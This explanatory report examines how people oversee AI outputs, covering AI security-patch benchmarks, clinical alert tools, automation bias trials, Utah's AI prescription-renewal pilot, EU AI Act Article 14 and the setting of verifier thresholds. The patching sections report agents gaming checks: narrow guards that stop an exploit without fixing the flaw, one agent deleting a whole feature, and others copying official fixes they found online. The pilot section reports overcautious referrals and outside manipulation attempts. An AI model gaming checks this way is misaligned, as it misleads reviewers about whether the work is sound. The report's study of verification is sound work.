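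The grades are unreliable. In the cases that people reviewed, models grading their own patches chose the same one of five outcomes as the human reviewers only 65.9% of the time, and the two models disagreed on 36.8% of all patches. Some grades were too harsh, with about 8% of the verdicts on one program counting an intended change in behaviour as a fault. The grading also missed real faults. The official Linux fix introduced a new flaw, 248 AI patches repeated it, and the automatic grader caught it in only 24 of them. The true clean-fix rate could therefore be higher or lower than 26%.

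The figure is also hard to judge without knowing how people would have done. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a critique by Davi Ottenheimer, points out that the study offers only two human fixes for comparison, both defective. In a larger sample from Trail of Bits' consulting work, developers' first fixes failed to resolve 283 of the 2,265 flaws reported to clients (12.5%). Those developers had detailed reports on their own software, and the flaws weren't chosen for difficulty, so the 12.5% isn't directly comparable with 1Password's 53.9%. Strict reviewers also reject plenty of good human work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), which covers general code, maintainers (the people who look after a project) assessed 47 human-written changes that had already been merged and would have accepted only 68%.

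1Password revised its post in October to say that the researchers had modelled plausible constraints, such as default settings, cost limits and wrong information, and to acknowledge that these may have limited what the tools could produce. The company has published all the patches and suggests testing next whether stronger checking would improve the results. This is a reasonable answer, since developers do sometimes give an agent a bad diagnosis. But the researchers' figure depends on how often they chose to do so, so it can't serve as the general error rate of AI patches.

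### Stopping the exploit and fixing the flaw

Two later benchmarks apply a weak check and a stronger one to the same patches. In a paper published in October 2026, Le and colleagues collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects. They checked whether each patch stopped the crash and then ran the tests the developers had added with the official fix. Shen and colleagues chose 213 tasks in which the right fix lies outside the functions in the crash report. They ran related exploits on each patched program, compared its output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly patched version, and ran the project's tests.

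| Test set | Model | Stopped the supplied exploit | Passed the stronger check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 past bugs | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| 112 past bugs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| 112 past bugs | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |
| 213 harder tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| 213 harder tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 97.2% | 59.2% |

Even for the best models, 33% to 42% of the patches that stopped the exploit failed the stronger check. The projects' older tests were little help in finding these faulty patches, as 94.6% of Opus 4.7's patches passed those tests. The stronger checks are also imperfect. A developers' test can reject a sound patch because it behaves differently from the official one. Manual review also found that about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check in *PatchBench* left part of the cause unfixed.

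When Shen and colleagues raised the budget for Codex from $5 to $25 per task, its success rate rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Among the 81 Codex patches that stopped the exploit but failed the full check, the most common failure was a narrow guard near the crash, which occurred in 41 of them. In another case, a different agent deleted the entire feature that contained the flaw.

Le and colleagues also show that test conditions can easily change a score. Telling the model how to build and test C and C++ projects raised the share of crashes it stopped from 72% to 92%, but raised the share of patches that passed the developers' tests only from 28% to 36%. One agent with web access found the official fix online and followed it, and another agent found an earlier version of the fix in the project's history. Other errors made scores too low, as when a correct patch failed because the agent's new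 test clashed with the developers' test file. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, turns these findings into questions for vendors, such as whether a score counts only stopped crashes and whether the agent could see the project's history.

AI models are getting better at patching security flaws. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports results on 63 flaws from a US government contest. A 2025 agent correctly patched 33 of them (52%), and the best agent in early 2026 patched about 45 (71%).

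### Writing is cheap and checking is not

In 1Password's study, one attempt at a patch, including automatic validation, cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At a clean-fix rate of 26%, a developer would need about four attempts on average to get one clean patch. Those attempts would cost roughly $10 in total, less than the work of identifying which patch is clean.

Trail of Bits reports that its engineers spend about 30 minutes preparing and reviewing a simple backport, which adapts an existing fix to an older version of a program, and about three hours on a more involved one. At an assumed $100 an hour, that labor costs $50 to $300 per backport. Backports are easier than other patches because a correct fix already exists and the reviewer can compare the backport with it.

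A reviewer of a new patch has to look for routes to the flaw that nobody has reported and for side effects that may appear much later. Trail of Bits describes an example in freenginx, a web server that can run small programs called callbacks. The server sometimes tried to use a callback after it had been destroyed. An AI agent and the project's maintainer wrote separate patches that kept the callback alive for longer. The maintainer's patch covered all three vulnerable routes, but the agent's missed one. Both patches caused a new crash when a request timed out, because cleaning up the callback could run code that still needed the request. To notice this, a reviewer has to understand how the server starts and ends a request, which is most of the knowledge needed to write the patch.

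Human approval doesn't catch every error either. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the firm's project with OpenAI, in which engineers direct agents and check their patches before offering them to open-source maintainers. By mid-September, maintainers had merged 126 of the 186 code changes they had ruled on, 33 of them after security-related revisions. They rejected only four explicitly on technical grounds. The firm later examined over 130 merged patches and confirmed 21 regressions, in which a patch broke something that used to work. None broke a security protection. That is about 16 regressions per 100 patches that both an engineer and a maintainer had approved, so operators need to audit patches after approval too.

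Meanwhile, unfixed flaws are accumulating. Anthropic wrote in a May 2026 statement, quoted by 1Password, that progress on software security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. Many flaws stay open even after someone has written a fix. Trail of Bits counted 2,006 known flaws that developers had fixed in a newer version of the Linux kernel but not in the oldest supported one. By late October, its project had helped get 149 such fixes into older versions.

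The cost rule covers this dilemma if c also includes the risk of attack while the patch waits. Suppose 30% of patches are wrong, a wrong patch costs a firm $20,000, and the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones. A review then saves $3,600 on average, or $3,300 after paying $300 for the reviewer's time, so it is worthwhile if the wait costs less than $3,300. For a flaw that attackers are already using, waiting might cost an average of $1,000 a day, so the firm should review the patch within about three days or release it unreviewed. For an obscure flaw with an expected loss of $10 a day, the patch could wait almost a year.

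The order in which people review patches matters, because a reviewer who takes them as they arrive may spend a week on obscure flaws while a dangerous one remains unpatched.

### Who decides, and who answers for a bad patch

In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an agent that finds and patches security flaws. By then it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects. The company's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, and each project's maintainers decided whether to merge it.

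GitHub's Agentic Autofix writes a fix for a security alert, reruns the software that raised the alert, runs the project's tests and proposes a code change, leaving the decision to the customer. In *GitHub Agentic Autofix* (Zorz, 2026), GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira explains that customers can group fixes into batches and set the pace, so they needn't receive thousands of proposals overnight. He advises them to remove duplicate and false alerts first, then start with flaws that attackers can reach in important systems.

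There is good reason to doubt Oliveira's claim that the agent's checks ensure that fixes are effective and break nothing, because most of the faulty patches in Le and colleagues' test also passed the project's older tests. Oliveira also reports that an earlier version of the tool, which only made suggestions, helped customers clear their backlogs four times as fast as people working alone, but some of the fixes counted may have been incomplete.

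When Zorz asked who is responsible if a patch fixes one flaw and introduces another, Oliveira answered that GitHub is accountable for the quality of its suggestions and that customers decide what to merge. Firms usually treat outside code this way, but it leaves the customer with the harder job, because whoever merges the patch has to deal with the consequences and may know less about the flaw than the agent's developers do. The arrangement works better if the agent has to supply evidence that a reviewer can check quickly.

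Trail of Bits has released a tool that requires evidence that a patch stops an exploit. The tool runs the exploit three times. The exploit must succeed on the original code, fail on the patched code, and succeed again after the patch is removed. The last run rules out some other change as the reason the attack failed. Another of the firm's tools requires the agent to try at least one different route to the same flaw. Anthropic similarly advised 1Password to check patches by running them rather than only reading them, and to keep experts as the final reviewers for now.

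### Which patches could skip prior approval

Vercel and Meta already approve some routine code changes automatically, but security patches are rarely routine. The best candidates for automatic approval are backports in which the official fix fits the older version unchanged. People have already reviewed the fix, so the remaining risk is that it behaves differently in the older code. If the project's tests pass and the operator can revert the patch within minutes, reviewing it after it is applied is probably enough. Trail of Bits started with such fixes in the Linux kernel, though it still asked the maintainers to apply them.

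Temporary measures during an attack could also be automated. An agent could block the input or switch off the affected feature at once, as long as the flaw stays on the list of open problems and a person reviews the change within hours. Le and colleagues call a patch that blocks the exploit but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That goes too far when attackers are already using the exploit.

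A firm might also automate small patches to internal tools that outsiders can't reach, once it has measured how often such patches are wrong. It can run a silent trial on flaws it has already fixed, in which the agent patches the old code and the firm compares those patches with its own fixes. 1Password released its software partly for such trials. The firm has to hide the later history of the code from the agent and cut off its web access, so that it can't look up the fixes. If the code is public, the model may still remember them. On one older benchmark, Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the official ones. Few firms have fixed enough flaws of one kind for a trial without errors to show that the error rate is low.

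A person should still approve patches to login systems, access rights and encryption before they are applied, because a small mistake there can create a new vulnerability. In go-jose, a library for encrypted messages, one of Trail of Bits' patches fixed a crash but exposed a gap in the checks, so the library accepted messages whose key had the wrong length until a later patch closed the gap. Prior approval also makes sense when nobody has established the cause of the flaw, when the patch changes behaviour on purpose, or when many other programs use the code. A maintainer can revert a change to a popular library, but users who have installed the faulty version will keep it until they update.

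Reviewers of these patches have to know the code. A reviewer who only reruns the supplied exploit and the existing tests repeats the agent's own checks and will catch almost none of the remaining errors.

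## AI in the clinic: advice a clinician can reject and prescription renewals without one

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that checks the clinician's notes as they are written during each visit and warns of likely mistakes. The clinician decides whether to change anything, so this is the strictest form of prior approval. In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing a handover that would end with AI renewing prescriptions and doctors checking only a sample afterwards.

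### When AI Consult interrupts

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the tool works. The patient's electronic record has separate fields for the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. Each time the clinician finishes one and moves on, the software sends the record so far to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o in the study. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

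- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety problem. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can still leave the decision as it was. If the clinician changes it, the model checks again.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. At first the software ran its check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and didn't want to take it back. Penda also had to raise the threshold for red, because early versions gave an alert whenever the patient's history was incomplete. Clinicians start to ignore alerts that come too often.

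An older version of the tool gave advice only on request. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases from that version and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could grade. By the 3/n rule, up to 3% of the advice could still have been harmful, or about 30 visits a day at Penda's volume. That rate is acceptable only if clinicians reject most of the bad advice.

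### Fewer errors, from a high starting point

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran the tool without showing any alerts. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors then graded the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

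The paper reports the relative reduction in each kind of error and the number of visits needed to prevent one such error. Together, these figures imply the approximate error rates in the last two columns.

| Kind of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% | 32% |
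| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

The graders still found a treatment error in almost half of the visits where clinicians had the tool. Like the text correctors, AI Consult was used where errors were common, and it would probably help less in a clinic that made few.

The graders worked only from visit records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more down, so some of the improvement may be in the notes instead of the care. This is most likely in history-taking, which had the largest reduction in errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the graders and took part in the analysis. The measured reduction in treatment errors was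 13% when doctors graded the visits and 22% when a language model did, so using doctors was the right choice.

### Coaching clinicians to act on alerts

To measure how clinicians responded to the alerts, Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts and had to acknowledge them left only slightly fewer visits in red than clinicians who didn't see them.

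In March, Penda began coaching its clinicians. Respected colleagues in each clinic discussed real cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care, and each clinician learned their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers'. The rate then fell substantially, and the tool's effect on clinical errors grew. Coaching may not be the only cause. During the first month, Penda had also fixed software delays, cutting the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also asked clinicians who had been writing their notes after the patient had collected the medicine to write them during the visit.

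If the left-in-red rate is used as a target, a clinician who correctly rejects a bad alert gets a worse score. Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so it was reasonable to encourage clinicians to follow them. But this could also teach clinicians to follow wrong alerts. Penda could reduce this risk by having a doctor grade a sample of the rejected alerts and removing the justified rejections from the score.

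The clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. Over the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%. Margondai and colleagues discuss a colonoscopy study that suggests AI might instead erode skill. The detection rate for precancerous growths among 19 experienced specialists working without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced it. The drop may not reflect lost skill, since the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the specialists found about as many advanced growths as before. If AI does erode skill, the clinician's power to reject its advice becomes less valuable over time.

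### Do clinicians catch wrong advice?

Penda's study can't show how often its clinicians would catch a bad suggestion, because nobody planted any. A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 included deliberate errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether wrong advice harms the diagnoses of doctors who have been taught about AI's weaknesses. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got suggestions with serious errors in three of the six cases.

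According to Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare technology, doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The trial reported a gap of 14 percentage points, presumably after a statistical adjustment, since the raw difference is 11.6. Doctors given flawed advice also got their first-choice diagnosis right 18.3 points less often.

These averages understate how much a wrong suggestion hurt, because the flawed group received error-free advice in half of its cases. If both groups did equally well on cases with sound advice, the flawed group scored about 23 points lower on the others. The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether ChatGPT helps or harms overall. But it does show that a course on AI and the freedom to ignore its advice weren't enough to protect doctors from its errors.

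Psychologists had found a similar effect in simulated flight decades earlier. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared people monitoring instruments with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Aviation Today (2000) describes the participants as 80 student volunteers. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it missed 41% of those events, compared with 3% for the students without it.

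*Automation* reports that, on the same events, people performed modestly better with an aid than without one when the aid made no error. Suppose an aid misses one event in 20 and its users do 38 points worse on that one. That lowers their average by 1.9 points, so they do better overall with the aid if it improves their performance on the other 19 by an average of more than 2 points. They may then make fewer mistakes in total but notice almost none of the events the aid misses.

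AI Consult creates the same danger when it shows a green tick beside a wrong diagnosis, since a clinician who sees the tick may stop looking for the right one. Penda added the tick because clinicians who saw no signal kept waiting for one. The graders judged whole visits, however, so the reductions in error already reflect any mistakes that misplaced ticks caused.

### Ways to keep reviewers alert

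A common proposal is that reviewers reach their own judgment before they see the machine's. AI Consult works roughly this way, since it comments on a diagnosis only after the clinician has entered one. In the Pakistani trial, doctors could read ChatGPT's answer before forming a view. The risk of deciding first is that clinicians may then ignore good advice, as Penda's first month shows.

Another approach is to tell reviewers how far to trust each suggestion. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a randomised trial of this with 72 doctors trained in AI, again with serious errors in three of six cases. The registry entry by Lahore University of Management Sciences describes two prompts, a reminder of the model's usual accuracy and a colour showing its confidence in each case. The reminder resembles what worked on Lijo's AI reviewer, which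 checked far more when given the true error rate. The colours are useful only if the model's confidence is low when its advice is wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which language models usually put their confidence at 80% to 100%, whether or not they were right, so the colour could show high confidence in wrong advice and make doctors more likely to accept it.

Planting known errors directly measures how well reviewers catch mistakes, but a precise estimate takes many planted errors. If a doctor catches 12 of 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. With 60 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. Planting errors may also make reviewers more vigilant, because in laboratory studies people's use of an aid changed more after they saw it fail than after they saw it work. In a clinic, the planted cases should involve fictional patients so that a missed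 error can't reach a real one.

### Utah's handover in three phases

Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. State and federal law don't normally let software do this, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it wouldn't intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

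The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the details with a national prescription database, and the patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. The software either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine or change a dose.

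Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews every one afterwards.
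3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The first phase has since become stricter. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the state's approval, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The signed contract had required only 250 patients in total, although Fortune (2026) described the rule as 250 per category when the pilot launched in January.

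The contract lists 192 drugs, including contraceptives, blood thinners and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. Doctronic also left out injectable drugs. The state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache medicine containing the sedative butalbital.

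### Results from the first phase

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated its disagreements with the supervising clinicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at most. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found potential weaknesses. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it planned to measure most of them later.

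Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. A second doctor looked at the case when the first wanted more information. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases.

The 97% approval rate is a lenient measure because a second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned, and so could raise the rate but never lower it. If a second doctor had also looked at the approved cases and questioned one in 20, both doctors would have approved only about 86% of the AI's recommendations. The state's slides for the medical board, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Healthcare AI*, give a fairer comparison. Reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other, so some of the disagreement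 reflects differences between doctors.

Agreement can also be too high, because the reviewers work for Doctronic and see the AI's recommendation along with information it gathered. If automation bias leads them to approve a bad renewal, that renewal counts as a success. If a patient forgets to mention a kidney problem, the AI and the doctor may both approve the renewal for the same wrong reason. A member of the Utah Medical Licensing Board pointed out at a meeting that the AI's judgment depends on the history it receives. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which could reduce reviewer bias by having outside doctors judge cases without seeing the AI's answer, and could catch omissions by comparing patients' accounts with their medical records.

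The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and reviewers called 31% of those referrals, or about 9% of all requests, overcautious. An unnecessary referral can also do harm, because a patient who waits for a doctor may run out of medicine. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. But tuning it would create a new configuration, so the count towards 250 should arguably restart.

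### Are 250 reviews enough?

If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the error rate at 1.2%. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At a 1.2% error rate, 240 of 20,000 renewals would be wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are, and most of the disagreements so far seem mild.

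The original rule was much weaker than 1.2% suggests, because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would average little more than one case per drug. The new rule helps a good deal. If the groups are the nine classes in the contract's drug list, doctors will review at least 2,250 renewals before every group has advanced. But the classes are broad. Flecainide was in the same class as common blood pressure pills, so the cardiovascular group could have reached 250 clean renewals without any flecainide prescriptions. Removing flecainide solved that case, but blood thinners such as rivaroxaban still share a class with aspirin. A separate minimum for each higher-risk drug would be safer.

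The 3/n rule also assumes a clean record, which Doctronic doesn't have. If the AI had recommended 250 renewals and about eight of them (3%) had no approval from either doctor, the true rate of such cases could be as high as 6%. Many of these cases may be requests for a recent blood test rather than dangerous mistakes, but the state would need to separate the two before it could use the rule.

Utah's agreement with another company, Legion Health, sets a pass mark, while Doctronic's contract only lists what the company must measure. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's AI must agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail the first test. Legion's AI can pass the first test with up to four disagreements, which is consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to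 about 3.6%. It can pass the second with up to nine, which lowers that limit to about 1.6%. These limits are useful, but if a pass mark is higher than the rate at which doctors agree with each other, a good system could fail or reviewers could be tempted to approve too readily.

Most errors in the second phase should be fixable if the doctor's review comes within days, because the patient has usually been taking the drug already and the doctor can tell them to stop. The third phase protects individual patients much less. If Doctronic renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and two are dangerous, a 10% sample has about a one in five chance of including at least one. Pharmacists can also see which renewals came from an AI and refer any of them to a doctor, but they have less information about the patient than the AI does.

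Utah has stricter rules for newer pilots in which AI recommends a first treatment, such as a cream for mild acne. Two doctors must independently approve every prescription in the first stage. To advance, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a condition that should have stopped it. A severe incident at any stage returns the system to full human review. Adding this automatic step back would improve Doctronic's contract. The state can end that pilot at any time, but only if someone decides to.

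### The dispute over the pilot

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's immediate suspension. It objected that nobody had consulted it beforehand and argued that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied the next day that a doctor was approving every renewal in phase one. This was true, but the board's concern about outdated treatment applies mainly to the later phases. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

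The state's best argument is that ordinary renewals aren't very careful either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the AI should have access to patients' existing medical records, and points to the limited information that clinicians often use for renewals. Doctronic's proposal notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects every time could be an improvement even if it makes some errors. The pilot could test this by mixing ordinary renewals into the cases reviewers see and comparing error rates.

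Other critics focus on responsibility. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites Michelle Mello of Stanford, who considers Doctronic's liability for injuries unclear and warns that companies can change an AI tool after its approval with less scrutiny. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania wants a licensing system for medical AI. Utah's documents support Mello's first concern. In its list of questions and answers, the state tells the public that licensing standards for the responsible doctors are "untouched". Yet in the contract, it agrees not to enforce several rules on professional conduct against a doctor who serves only as the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. Patients can still sue, and the contract doesn't limit their claims against Doctronic.

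The pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began. Its first term ran until October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision by the state.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

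The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. An exception is AI that identifies people from their faces or other physical features, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other systems, the oversight has to suit the risk, so review after the output is produced could qualify if someone can still intervene in time.

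AI Consult would probably meet the override requirement, since clinicians can reject every alert, but the requirement on automation bias is harder to satisfy. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training on AI and still did worse with flawed advice, so the fact that reviewers were told about the bias is weak evidence that they can resist it. A hospital could produce better evidence by planting errors in the AI's advice and recording how many its doctors catch, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such a test.

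These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date covers AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices.

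## Using a pilot's expert judgments to set the release threshold

Utah's pilot tests one system as it stands. An operator who can adjust the release threshold needs a pilot that shows which threshold to use and whether that threshold is safe. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) propose a way to learn both from one set of expert verdicts.

The method is for a workflow with two AI models. A generator answers a task, and a verifier scores the answer from 0 to 1 and writes feedback. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software releases the answer. If not, the generator revises it and the verifier scores it again. When no answer passes within the allowed number of rounds, the task goes to a human expert. The operator has to choose a rule, which is a threshold and a round limit. For example, the rule might be to release the first answer that scores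 at least 0.95, and to send the task to the expert if none does within ten rounds.

### Why a stricter threshold can release more errors

A lower threshold or a higher round limit never reduces the automation rate, but either can move the released error rate up or down. Cho and Sun prove this with a small example. The generator gives three answers to each of three tasks. Its first and third answers are always right, and its second is always wrong. The verifier scores them like this:

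| | First answer (right) | Second answer (wrong) | Third answer (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Task B | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Task C | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.25, the software releases the first answer to A, the second to B and the third to C, and one in three is wrong. At 0.5, A's first answer no longer passes, so the software releases its second, which is wrong, and two in three are now wrong. At 0.75, all three are right. Changing the round limit affects the error rate just as unpredictably. At a threshold of 0.25, the share of released answers that are wrong is zero after one round, half after two and a third after three.

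More rounds also give the verifier more chances to make a mistake. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, warn that a verifier reliable on single answers can let errors accumulate when a generator keeps revising in response to its feedback. Suppose the generator never finds the right answer to a task, and each attempt has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the verifier. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a wrong answer passes within ten rounds is about 40%.

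Cho and Sun observed both effects on difficult financial questions. At a threshold of 0.90, allowing a second round raised the error rate among released answers from 13.5% to 14.4%. At 1.00, the highest possible score, allowing ten rounds instead of one lowered it from 6.3% to 1.5%, though only about 32 answers passed in the first round.

### From expert verdicts to an approved rule

Since neither the scores nor the strictness of a rule shows how safe it is, the operator has to test each rule on expert verdicts. The method has six steps:

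1. The operator fixes the candidate thresholds, the maximum number of rounds, the tolerated error rate and the confidence level.
2. The software assigns each pilot task to one of the thresholds at random, then runs the workflow until an answer passes or the rounds run out.
3. An expert judges each answer that passes. Tasks without a passing answer need no verdict, but they count when the operator estimates the automation rate. The pilot ends after a fixed number of verdicts.
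4. For each rule, the operator calculates how likely so few errors would be if the rule's true error rate were exactly at the limit.
5. The operator approves a rule if that probability is small enough, after a correction for testing many rules.
6. The operator adopts the approved rule with the highest estimated automation rate. If no rule qualifies, every task goes to an expert.

The experts judge exactly the answers that the rules would have released, which avoids the selective labels problem. One verdict can count towards several rules. If an answer passes in round two, its verdict applies to every round limit of two or more at the same threshold. The verdict doesn't apply to other thresholds, because they might have released a different answer to the same task.

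The test in step 4 is an exact binomial test. If experts judged R answers that a rule would have released and found B of them wrong, and α is the tolerated error rate, the probability is

P(Bin(R, α) ≤ B),

where Bin(R, α) is the number of errors among R independent answers that each have a chance α of being wrong.

The correction in step 5 is necessary because a bad rule can pass by luck. If five rules were all exactly at the limit and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 23%. Cho and Sun use a weighted form of Holm's method, which divides the permitted 5% among the rules. They give a third of it to rules that use all the rounds, because these automate the most at each threshold, and split the rest among rules with lower round limits. After each approval, the remaining rules get larger shares.

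If e is the true released error rate of the rule that the operator adopts, the guarantee is

P(e ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where 1 − δ is the confidence level, and sending everything to experts counts as an error rate of zero. With α and δ both at 5%, at least 95% of pilots run this way would end with a rule that is wrong no more than 5% of the time. This holds however poor the verifier's scores are, since a poor verifier only makes approval less likely. The guarantee covers the long-run average, so a particular week's answers can still exceed 5% by chance.

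### How many verdicts a rule needs

Suppose an operator tolerates a 5% error rate, wants 95% confidence and has only one candidate rule. The 3/n rule gives 60 clean verdicts, but the exact minimum is 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

With five thresholds and several round limits, a rule that uses all the rounds gets a fifteenth of the 5%, or 0.33%. It then needs 112 clean verdicts, since 0.95¹¹² is about 0.32%. One error among the verdicts raises the number required from 59 to 93 for a rule tested alone, and from 112 to 155 for one tested alongside others.

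Only verdicts at the rule's own threshold count towards the 112. If answers passed equally often at all five thresholds, the operator would need about 560 verdicts in total. Adding a threshold therefore takes more expert time, because it makes each test stricter and leaves fewer verdicts for each threshold.

These are the best cases. A rule whose true error rate is close to the limit needs far more verdicts, roughly four times as many each time the gap between the two halves. In one set of simulations, Cho and Sun set the limit at 10% and aimed to automate 90% of tasks. They needed 600 verdicts to reach that goal in at least nine pilots out of ten when the rule's error rate was 5%, and 16,300 when it was 9%. They also prove that choosing more cleverly which answers to judge cannot avoid this kind of growth. Running the AI more often shows how many answers pass, but not how many of those an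 expert would accept.

### The financial question-answering study

Cho and Sun tested the method on MultiHiertt, a set of questions about the text and tables in companies' financial reports. A typical question asks how fast a division's service revenue grew in the year when its product sales were highest. In each of ten rounds, GPT-5.4-mini answered the same 8,495 questions and a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, scored the answers. The share of correct answers rose from 54% in the first round to 78% in the second and 89% in the tenth. Releasing every answer after the tenth round would have meant an 11% error rate, above the 5% limit.

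They tried three thresholds (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) at 90% confidence, repeated the pilot 30 times for each number of verdicts, and tested the chosen rules on 1,000 other questions. The average automation rate rose from 2.50% with 1,000 verdicts to 24.17% with 5,000, while the released error rate stayed near 1.20%.

The averages rise gradually because they combine pilots that approved one particular rule with pilots that automated nothing. With 1,000 verdicts, 27 of the 30 pilots sent every question to an expert. The other three approved a threshold of 1.00 with up to ten rounds, which automated 25% of the test questions. With 5,000 verdicts, 29 of the 30 approved the same rule. The extra verdicts made approval more likely but did not change the rule's performance. The rule's observed error rate of 1.20% is three errors in 250 released answers, so its true error rate could be as high as about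 3.5%, which is still within the limit.

For comparison, Cho and Sun tried rules that use no expert verdicts and release an answer after several high scores in a row. On the same test questions, the rules performed as follows:

| Rule | Automation rate | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.90, three times in a row | 86.90% | 8.17% |
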